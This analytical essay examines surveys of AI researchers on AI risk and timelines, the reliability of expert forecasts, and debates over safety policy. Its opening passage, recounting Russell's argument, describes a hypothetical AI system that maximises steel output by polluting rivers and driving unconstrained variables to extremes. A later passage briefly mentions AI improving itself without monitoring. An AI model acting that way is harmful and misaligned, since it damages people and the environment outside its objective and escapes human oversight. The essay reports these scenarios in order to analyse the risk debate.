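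Russell adds that if a system optimises something that involves *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a company tells a system to produce as much steel as possible, and the objective doesn't include clean rivers. The system will pollute the rivers as much as it needs to to produce the last tonne. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted. He doesn't say in this passage when AI of this kind might arrive.

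Respondents then answered three multiple-choice questions:

- **Does the argument point at an important problem?** 11% said it was not a real problem and 19% that it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field.
- **How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI?** 22% said much less valuable, 41% less valuable, 28% as valuable, 7% more valuable and 1.4% much more valuable.
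- **How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI?** 42% thought it about as hard, 33% harder and 26% easier.

So 70% called the problem at least moderately important, while 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems.

In a separate question, respondents said how much society should prioritise "AI safety research" relative to the current level. In the detailed results, 47% wanted more or much more, 41% about the same, and 11% less or much less. The main text of the paper gives 48% for more and 12% for less, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 49% and 13% for the same survey. In all three sets of figures, about four times as many respondents wanted more as wanted less, but those who wanted more were just short of a majority.

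### How the answers fit together

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, suggested in 2017 that researchers found the problem plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. If so, many of them held a version of the "too early" objection.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them called the problem at least moderately important and also rated work on it less valuable than other work, because 70% and 63% add up to 133%. This may have nothing to do with timing. A researcher who calls a problem only "moderately important" will naturally think that other problems deserve her time more, this year or any year. About as many respondents called the problem moderately important or less (61%) as rated work on it less valuable (63%). The published totals don't show who gave which pair of answers, but they are what we would see if nearly everyone had ranked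 the problem consistently against others in the field.

The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers thought it was too early for this work. To measure that opinion, a survey would have to ask whether the same work would be worth more in ten or twenty years. Many of these respondents may have held the third version of the objection, that other problems deserve the effort more.

Many respondents wanted more safety research, but few thought work on Russell's problem more valuable than other work. These answers are compatible because the two questions cover different research. According to AI Impacts, the four examples of safety research were making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, formally verifying AI systems, studying policies to maximise the public benefits of AI, and researching long-term existential risks. Someone could therefore want much more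 work on interpretability and none on Russell's problem.

The questions also make different comparisons. The value question compares Russell's problem with the rest of AI, and the priority question compares society's present effort with what it ought to be. A respondent who wants society to spend more on all AI research can consistently answer "less valuable" to the first and "more" to the second.

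Advocates and sceptics of early work can both cite the survey accurately. Among respondents, 70% saw an important problem and few wanted less safety research, but 63% thought work on the problem less valuable than other work, and only 5% put it among the field's most important problems. AI Impacts reported that a third of researchers thought the work at least as valuable as other work, which is another way of stating the 63% result. It also found "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is fair for the premises, but generous for the conclusions if they include the claim that this problem deserves special effort now, since only about 8% rated work on it above other work.

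Alexander suspected that some researchers accepted the premises without facing their implications. He estimated that 50% gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, that about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and that 70% accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying the three, he got 14% who should have been seriously worried, nearly three times the 5% who put the problem among the most important in the field. He acknowledged that he didn't have each researcher's answers and was assuming the three views were unrelated.

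His first figure is also too high. It seems to come from the pooled forecast, which is earlier because of a minority who gave early dates. The median respondent saw a smaller chance than that under either wording of the question, so fewer than half held the view he attributes to 50%. The mismatch is therefore smaller than he calculated, and it isn't good evidence that researchers were failing to act on their own beliefs.

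### Etzioni's poll and two readings of "more than 25 years"

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, drew a much more reassuring conclusion from his own poll, which he reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 Fellows on his behalf in March 2016, and 80 (41%) replied.

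The questionnaire's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. The table shows the answers, with percentages converted into numbers of people.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
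| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 74 of the 80 Fellows (92.5%) thought superintelligence was either too remote to foresee or impossible. According to the subtitle of his article, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find his answer counted as a lack of concern. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. They got that figure by adding the six Fellows who expected it sooner to the 54 who chose "more than 25 years", who also make up most of Etzioni's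 92.5%.

Neither total is a good measure of opinion. "More than 25 years" covers both a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 3000. "Inevitable" overstates some Fellows' views, because someone who thought superintelligence fairly likely but far from certain had no better box to tick. But Dafoe and Russell offered their headline to show how easily the answers could be made to support the opposite conclusion, and their main objection, the comparison with climate change, doesn't depend on it.

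They also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, which he had set out to refute. More than half of that poll's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50%, so one would expect most of Etzioni's Fellows to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, noted that their more detailed comparison also found the results similar.

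Müller and Bostrom asked about harm, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. This is more relevant to Etzioni's conclusion than anything in his own poll, but only 29 of the hundred authors replied, so "more than half" could be as few as fifteen people.

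Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI's risks from data and that his article had supplied some. He did not return to the question of whether a date more than 25 years away rules out concern.

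The survey by Grace and colleagues, which ran between Etzioni's poll and his article, shows that some researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be distant and still thought the problem Russell describes was important. Half or more of the respondents put an even chance of HLMI at least 40 years away, and 70% of those shown Russell's argument called the problem at least moderately important. Unless the groups asked the different questions differed greatly, about a fifth or more must have held both views. Many others may have dismissed the problem because it was distant, but Etzioni couldn't infer that from the dates they gave.

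### How far apart the two sides were in practice

In May 2015, before either survey, Alexander argued in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that the public dispute exaggerated the practical disagreement. He wrote that sceptics kept saying that nobody was close to human-level AI or knew a clear route to it, and that calls to ban AI research were foolish. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk did too.

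People who worried about AI risk did not generally expect AGI sooner than AI scientists did. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser both expected it later than the scientists Müller and Bostrom had polled. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk, gave the latest date in a collection of predictions he compiled. The two advocates who wrote the 2014 World Economic Forum article also said they expected AGI later than AI scientists usually did. They wanted research to begin because they expected it to take several decades, as managing climate change does.

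Alexander concluded that the two sides differed over when to start preparing, but only slightly, because both thought a few capable people should begin preliminary work and nobody should panic. Yann LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising was worth thinking about, and proposed ethics panels like those set up before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often quoted as a voice of restraint, thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance of such scenarios was small.

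The researchers did agree, but only to a limited extent. A panel that drafts guidelines is a much smaller undertaking than a programme of technical research, and LeCun regarded research on controlling superintelligent AI as premature. Andrew Ng was an exception, saying he didn't know how to work productively on the problem. Alexander had also chosen his quotations by hand, to answer articles that quoted only sceptics. In the broader 2016 survey, 88% of respondents wanted society to give safety research at least as much priority as it already did. But the existing effort was small, so their answers don't show support for a large one.

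Alexander acknowledged that serious differences remained over how quickly to act. He thought they depended mostly on whether people could deal with the problem when it arose, or whether AI might improve so fast after reaching human level that only work done beforehand would help. Respondents in 2016 leaned towards expecting slower improvement. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 50% within thirty years. A researcher who expects decades between HLMI and such machines has a reason to postpone some of the work, however uncertain she is about when HLMI will arrive.

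### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Alexander had guessed in 2017 that the next survey might find a majority in favour of more safety research, and the 2022 survey did, by a wide margin.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | – |
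| It is very important or among the field's most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Work on it today is less valuable than on other problems | 63% | 40% | – |
| Work on it today is more valuable than on other problems | 8% | 27% | – |
| It is harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 47% | 69% | 70% |
| Society should give safety research less priority | 11% | 11% | – |

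The rise in support for safety research came from people who would earlier have answered "about the same". The share giving that answer fell from 41% to 20%, while the share who wanted less hardly changed. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT made AI a public concern in late 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of AI researchers, found that 68% already wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to be given higher priority.

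By 2022, 60% of respondents rated work on Russell's problem at least as valuable as work on other problems. Similar shares again called the problem moderately important or less (42%) and rated work on it less valuable than other work (40%). More respondents also thought the problem was hard. If they meant that it would take a long time to solve, that is a reason to start earlier, though a researcher might instead avoid a problem if she expects to make little progress on it.

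In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents still didn't generally think work on the problem was more valuable than work on other problems. They also gave some respondents a new definition of safety research that added reducing bias in AI models to the list of examples, but this made no detectable difference to the answers. The 70% who wanted more safety research therefore may not all have wanted more work on the long-term control of AGI.

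Each survey reached mostly different people, so the surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds. But changes in opinion about safety didn't follow changes in forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the pooled 50% date for HLMI barely moved, while the share who wanted more safety research rose by about twenty points. The next year the date moved thirteen years earlier, and that share rose by about one point. HLMI was six years closer in 2022 than in 2016, but that seems too little to explain the twenty-point rise, since the sudden shift in 2023 had almost no effect. An earlier expected date for AGI probably wasn't the main reason more researchers came to think safety work deserved priority.

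## If experts forecast AI badly, can their answers support any conclusion?

People who know how to build AI may still have no idea when AGI will arrive. Some of the best-known evidence for this came from *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI, both institutes concerned about AI risk. The paper concluded that no group of forecasters stood out for its skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, but part of its evidence came from a misread spreadsheet.

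### A task that suits experts badly

Experts tend to judge best when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI for 2045 may wait decades for feedback and then get it only once. Armstrong and Sotala checked AGI forecasting against the conditions that psychologists associate with good and bad expert performance. The only condition that clearly favoured the forecasters was that everybody expects some errors.

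Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes plenty of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long a project of known steps will take. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, although they know exactly what a proof must establish. Nobody knows whether AGI needs new insights, or which ones. Many forecasters argued that AGI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. That argument works only if AGI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't justify this assumption.

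### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant for her to be proven wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict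 AI will arrive just before they die, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, discovered the mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who relied on intuition could get this label, while one who argued from a model would not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their comparison was wrong.

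Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He thought all the groups except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The pattern is weak for ordinary AI researchers, since nearly as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away.

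Even with correct labels, the comparison could show only whether experts and non-experts named similar dates. It couldn't show who forecast better, because AGI had not arrived.

The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years also fits the surveys of the 2010s poorly. The median 50% date was about 27 years ahead in Müller and Bostrom's poll, and the pooled date was 45 years ahead in the 2016 survey. People who think AGI is twenty years away have more reason to publish a prediction than people who think it is centuries away, but a survey reaches some of both. If researchers always placed AGI at the same distance, the date in the 2022 survey should have been six years later than in the 2016 survey, but it was one year earlier.

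### Tetlock's experts, and why AI might be more predictable

In a long study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues cited this result in their paper on the 2016 survey, and admitted that AI might seem even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs.

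They still saw reasons for optimism about forecasting AI. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. So has AI's improvement at some tasks, including playing games and recognising images, and researchers could use those trends in their forecasts. The average of many forecasts also tends to be much more accurate than one randomly chosen person's forecast.

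These points support forecasts of measurable progress better than forecasts of AGI. We can use a steady trend to estimate when computers will reach a given speed, but not to determine what speed AGI requires, or whether a lack of speed is the obstacle. Averaging forecasts cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most respondents share.

A decade later, the research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. RAND values surveys because they record what people who know the technology believe and, when repeated, show how those people respond to events. But AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, trained forecasters usually don't know AI well, and no evidence shows whose view of AGI should count for more. RAND rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals,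 and specific dates for AGI as signals of low robustness.

RAND also gives a high rating to the recent shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. This rating seems too generous, because the people behind all three saw the same new AI systems appear. RAND itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

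The RAND review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and its discussion of calibration doesn't mention Grace's correction. Language models drafted most of the review, and its four human authors checked every reference, but a reference check can confirm that a paper makes a claim without showing that its authors later gave it up.

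### The advocates' reply

Armstrong and Sotala saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction", but they did not conclude that AGI was far away. Their point became a reply to people who dismissed the surveys but still said AGI was distant, because "not for a long time" is also a forecast. If experts can't predict when AGI will arrive, their confidence that it is far off is no more reliable than their confidence that it is near.

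Andrew Ng's own argument also implies that the date is uncertain. If human-level AI needs significantly different ideas, as he said, its arrival depends on insight, which is the hardest kind of progress to predict.

The White House science council discounted only the forecasts that AGI would arrive early, because AI researchers had so often been too optimistic. But until AGI arrives, only forecasts that put it too early can be proven wrong. Someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI would take two hundred years may have been badly wrong, though nobody can show it yet. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI is near, but it provides very little evidence about the accuracy of people who think it is distant.

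However, advocates who tell an objector that experts know nothing about the date can't then cite the experts' 10% chance of early arrival. Without the surveys, an onlooker has to rely on her prior, meaning the probabilities she would have given before seeing what the experts said.

### Two readers with different priors

Imagine two people in 2016, sixty years after the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Each would have said in 1956 that the chance of AGI still not existing after *t* years of research was

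*M* / (*M* + *t*)

where *M* is the number of years by which she would have given AGI an even chance. Both now know that sixty years of research have not produced it. The chance that it arrives within the next *n* years is therefore

*n* / (*M* + 60 + *n*)

The first reader sets *M* at 50 because she regards AGI as a difficult but fairly ordinary research goal. The second sets it at 3,000, close to Scott Aaronson's guess of a few thousand years. The first reader's probability of AGI within the next twenty years is then 20/130, or about 15%, and the second's is 20/3,080, or about 0.65%.

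Suppose each reader thinks there is some chance that the surveyed researchers can forecast AI well. If they can, she accepts their estimate of a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years. Otherwise, she keeps her own estimate.

| Weight given to the survey | First reader (*M* = 50) | Second reader (*M* = 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 15.4% | 0.65% |

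As the two readers lose faith in the survey, the first becomes more worried about early arrival and the second less. The first reader's own forecast is very wide, since it also gives a 35% chance that AGI is more than two hundred years away. The second reader's forecast puts that chance at 94%. Distrusting experts makes a reader more uncertain only if her forecast without them was already wide.

For preparation that would prevent a loss a hundred times its cost, the threshold is 1%, so going by their priors alone, the first reader should prepare and the second should not. But the second reader's estimate stays below 1% only if she gives the survey less than about 4% weight. She may have good reasons to give it little weight, such as the fact that the answers changed with the wording of the question, but to give it almost none she has to be nearly certain that the researchers know nothing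 relevant. She also needs a reason to choose 3,000 years instead of 50, and the failure of other people's forecasts isn't one.

### The objection that such probabilities should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to any use of numbers like these in government decisions. In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no sound basis.

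An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

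Their main example is a forecasting tournament in late 2022, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

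Past accuracy doesn't show whom to trust about very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

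Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers. They argue this partly because a government needs to give people a reason for restricting what they may do if the restriction is to be legitimate, and an unexplained guess doesn't provide one.

Readers replied that ignorance isn't a reason for inaction either. On AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would increase a risk that nobody could estimate. Another reader argued that governments have to choose between priorities, and that any choice implies a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor had placed the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before restricting AI, but a much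 weaker reason to reject a grant for safety research.

### From extinction to dates

The 2024 essay applies only in part to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Those forecasts require a view only on whether AI will become powerful enough, while a forecast of extinction also requires a view on whether people will then lose control of it.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive and forecasts of extinction both lack precedent and theory to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AGI's arrival based on the brain's computing power are far less reliable than models of asteroid impacts. Experts' answers about dates also vary widely, although less than their answers about extinction.

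The argument about small risks is weaker here, because 10% is not a very small probability. In Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, the number of forecasts needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will state. Raising ε from 1% to 10% cuts the number from about a hundred million to about ten thousand, which is still more forecasts than one person is likely to make about AI.

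Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, because people can check the results and learn whose forecasts to trust. With AGI, they worry about how forecasts define it. When they wrote, more than 1,300 users of the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the site had defined parity as performance on graduate exams, which they thought meant little for policy. They wrote that if they had believed the same forecast about real AGI, they would have favoured making its safe arrival a global priority.

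They therefore accept that the date matters, and their argument doesn't support anyone who is sure that AGI is distant. It does count against using the surveys' 10% in a cost-benefit calculation to justify costly restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast. In his slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". The essay behind the talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), presents this as the median outcome but gives no probabilities for it. Readers who take their 2024 argument seriously should be as cautious about this forecast as about a survey's estimate of 2061.

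### Policies that work without a date

The 2025 essay recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI whatever form it takes. It also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. According to a summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the proposals include protecting democratic institutions, building the technical skills needed for defences, monitoring risks, and funding research on the harms of AI in use. Some of the measures assume that AI will remain under human control, so they don't suit every scenario equally well.

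In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed a simple test: governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. To apply it, add to the earlier cost calculation a benefit *V* that the measure brings whatever happens. With a cost *C*, a prevented loss *B* and a chance *p* that AGI arrives within the lead time, the measure is worthwhile when

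*p* × *B* + *V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > (*C* − *V*) / *B*

A measure passes their test without an estimate of *p* if *V* alone exceeds *C*. A team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities might qualify, because it would also catch faults in the systems people already use. RAND recommends similar investments, including technical expertise in government and better ways to evaluate AI and track its progress, because these would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

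People with very different forecasts have agreed on such measures. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. That November, three of them wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for the magazine Asterisk. The *AI 2027* side expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected ordinary, gradual economic growth. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, both sides supported independent audits, transparency from developers and a greater ability for governments to track AI. They also wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself without monitoring.

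They disagree about measures that cost more than they return if AGI is distant. If a project costs $10 million, brings $8 million of benefits in any case and would prevent a $200 million loss, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1%. Research useful only for controlling superintelligent AI has a *V* close to zero, so the case for it depends much more on *p*. Distrust of the surveys therefore weakens the case for this research most. Restrictions on AI development are even harder to agree on, because Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic ones would make things worse. The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would probably begin to improve itself rapidly within two to ten years. They thought this would overturn their critics' estimates of what AI can't do.

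## How have the forecasts of the 2010s compared with what happened?

Nobody can fully score the 2016 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet, because its date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2061. But Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach thirty-two narrower milestones, and the pooled forecasts put twenty of them within ten years. That period ended in the summer of 2026.

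### Nine milestones from the 2016 survey

A random group of at least 24 respondents answered each milestone question. The waits below run from the survey, in May and June 2016, to the date by which the pooled forecast gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Median wait | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 5.6 years | Start of 2022 | Late |
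| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | Start of 2020 | Roughly on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years | Mid-2022 | Disputed |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years | Early 2025 | About five years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 years | Start of 2026 | About three years early |
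| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years | 2050 | More than twenty years early |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 years | 2049 | Open |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 43.4 years | Late 2059 | Disputed, but over thirty years early if met |

The two physical tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets, have both taken longer than forecast. In October 2022, several months after the forecast date for laundry, a team at Berkeley reported that its robot could fold thirty to forty garments an hour, a record for robots but far slower than a practised shop worker. Robots have since folded a wider range of clothes in demonstrations, but usually more slowly than a person. As of late 2024, no robot could assemble whatever LEGO set it was given.

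The survey asked when tasks would become feasible, so a milestone can be met without a public demonstration. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Laundry folding arguably met this standard before any robot did it well, because few large laboratories were trying.

The game forecasts did better. In July 2019, Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker, though it never played in the World Series of Poker. That October, well before the forecast date, DeepMind's AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players, though this doesn't show that it could beat the very best players half the time. In March 2020, another DeepMind program, Agent57, exceeded the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual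 Atari benchmark.

The largest errors were about writing and mathematics. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a high-school exam that includes essays. GPT-4 got only two out of five on the English exams, but the milestone specified a history essay, so the model probably met it. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. The model worked on a past paper and used a great deal of computing power, so it did not compete on the same terms as the students.

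It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the milestone for publishable mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems, in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October. Mathematicians have not yet validated the prize solution, and doing so could take several years. The milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, rather than only solve problems people have posed, and to work routinely and autonomously.

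The bestseller question remains open, partly because a book's sales also depend on publicity and on how readers feel about a machine author. But researchers soon moved their forecast earlier. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the 2016 answers put the 50% date at 2059, and when they asked again in 2019, it was 2034. They suggest that new language models may explain the change. Over the same period, the date for human-level AI moved later by only two years.

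Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry twenty-eight years before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. AI reached the Putnam standard first, or at nearly the same time if the robots' laundry folding is judged generously. The respondents were wrong about which tasks were hard for machines, as well as about the speed of progress. The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, including physical ones. If robots continue to lag, AI could do nearly all intellectual work long before it meets that definition.

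These nine milestones are a selection, and scoring the respondents fairly would require judging all thirty-two. The respondents expected some milestones too early and others too late, so it is too simple to say that experts underestimated AI.

### The moving date for human-level AI

The surveys used almost the same HLMI question each time. For the fourth survey, the figures come from Portfolio.hu.

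| Survey fielded | Authors invited from | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | The same two conferences | 2059 | 37 |
| Autumn 2023 | Four more publication venues as well | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | The same six venues | 2042 | 18 |

Grace and colleagues later changed the 2022 figure to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data cleaning. This is why they say the forecast next moved by thirteen years.

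The wider sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain that move, since Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. A change in where respondents had studied is also unlikely to explain it. In 2023, people educated in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone else, so even replacing an entirely non-Asian-educated sample with an entirely Asian-educated one would move the date by only about eleven years. The question's wording can't explain the shift either, because both rounds averaged the same two versions. Even on the version that produced later dates, respondents in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

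The 2024 sample has a different weakness. The researchers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people invited by mistake. They think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner, a fuller sample would have given an even earlier date.

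Someone whose forecast covers a century can reasonably move its midpoint by thirteen years in little over a year after important news, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. But GPT-3, an earlier language model in the same family, had been available for two years when the 2022 survey ran. Some respondents may have changed their dates because ChatGPT made them notice progress that had already happened.

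The estimates of 2061 and 2059 were much less settled than they looked. They were two years apart, but this showed only that similar groups gave similar answers in 2016 and 2022. Anyone who had planned a thirty-year research programme around 2061 would have had to redo the plan in 2023.

A forecaster who expects next year's news to shorten her timeline should shorten it now, so good forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. The pooled date moved earlier in all three later rounds, which might mean respondents react too slowly to progress. But three moves are weak evidence, and the small group that Zhang and colleagues contacted twice pushed its forecast fourteen years later between 2016 and 2019.

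The pooled 10% date for HLMI changed much less than the 50% date. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Someone whose argument relied only on a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years could have cited any of these surveys.

### Recent tests of forecasting skill

Forecasts for a year or two ahead can be scored while the forecasters still remember their reasons. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's answers to a survey about AI progress in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from representative of researchers.

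| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
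| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted the results of most technical tests well, although some of the starting values soon became outdated. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering, so a score of 40% was less of a leap. The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue and public concern, expecting about half the revenue that the companies achieved and about three times the actual level of concern. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

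Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of results therefore couldn't show which group had the better view of AGI.

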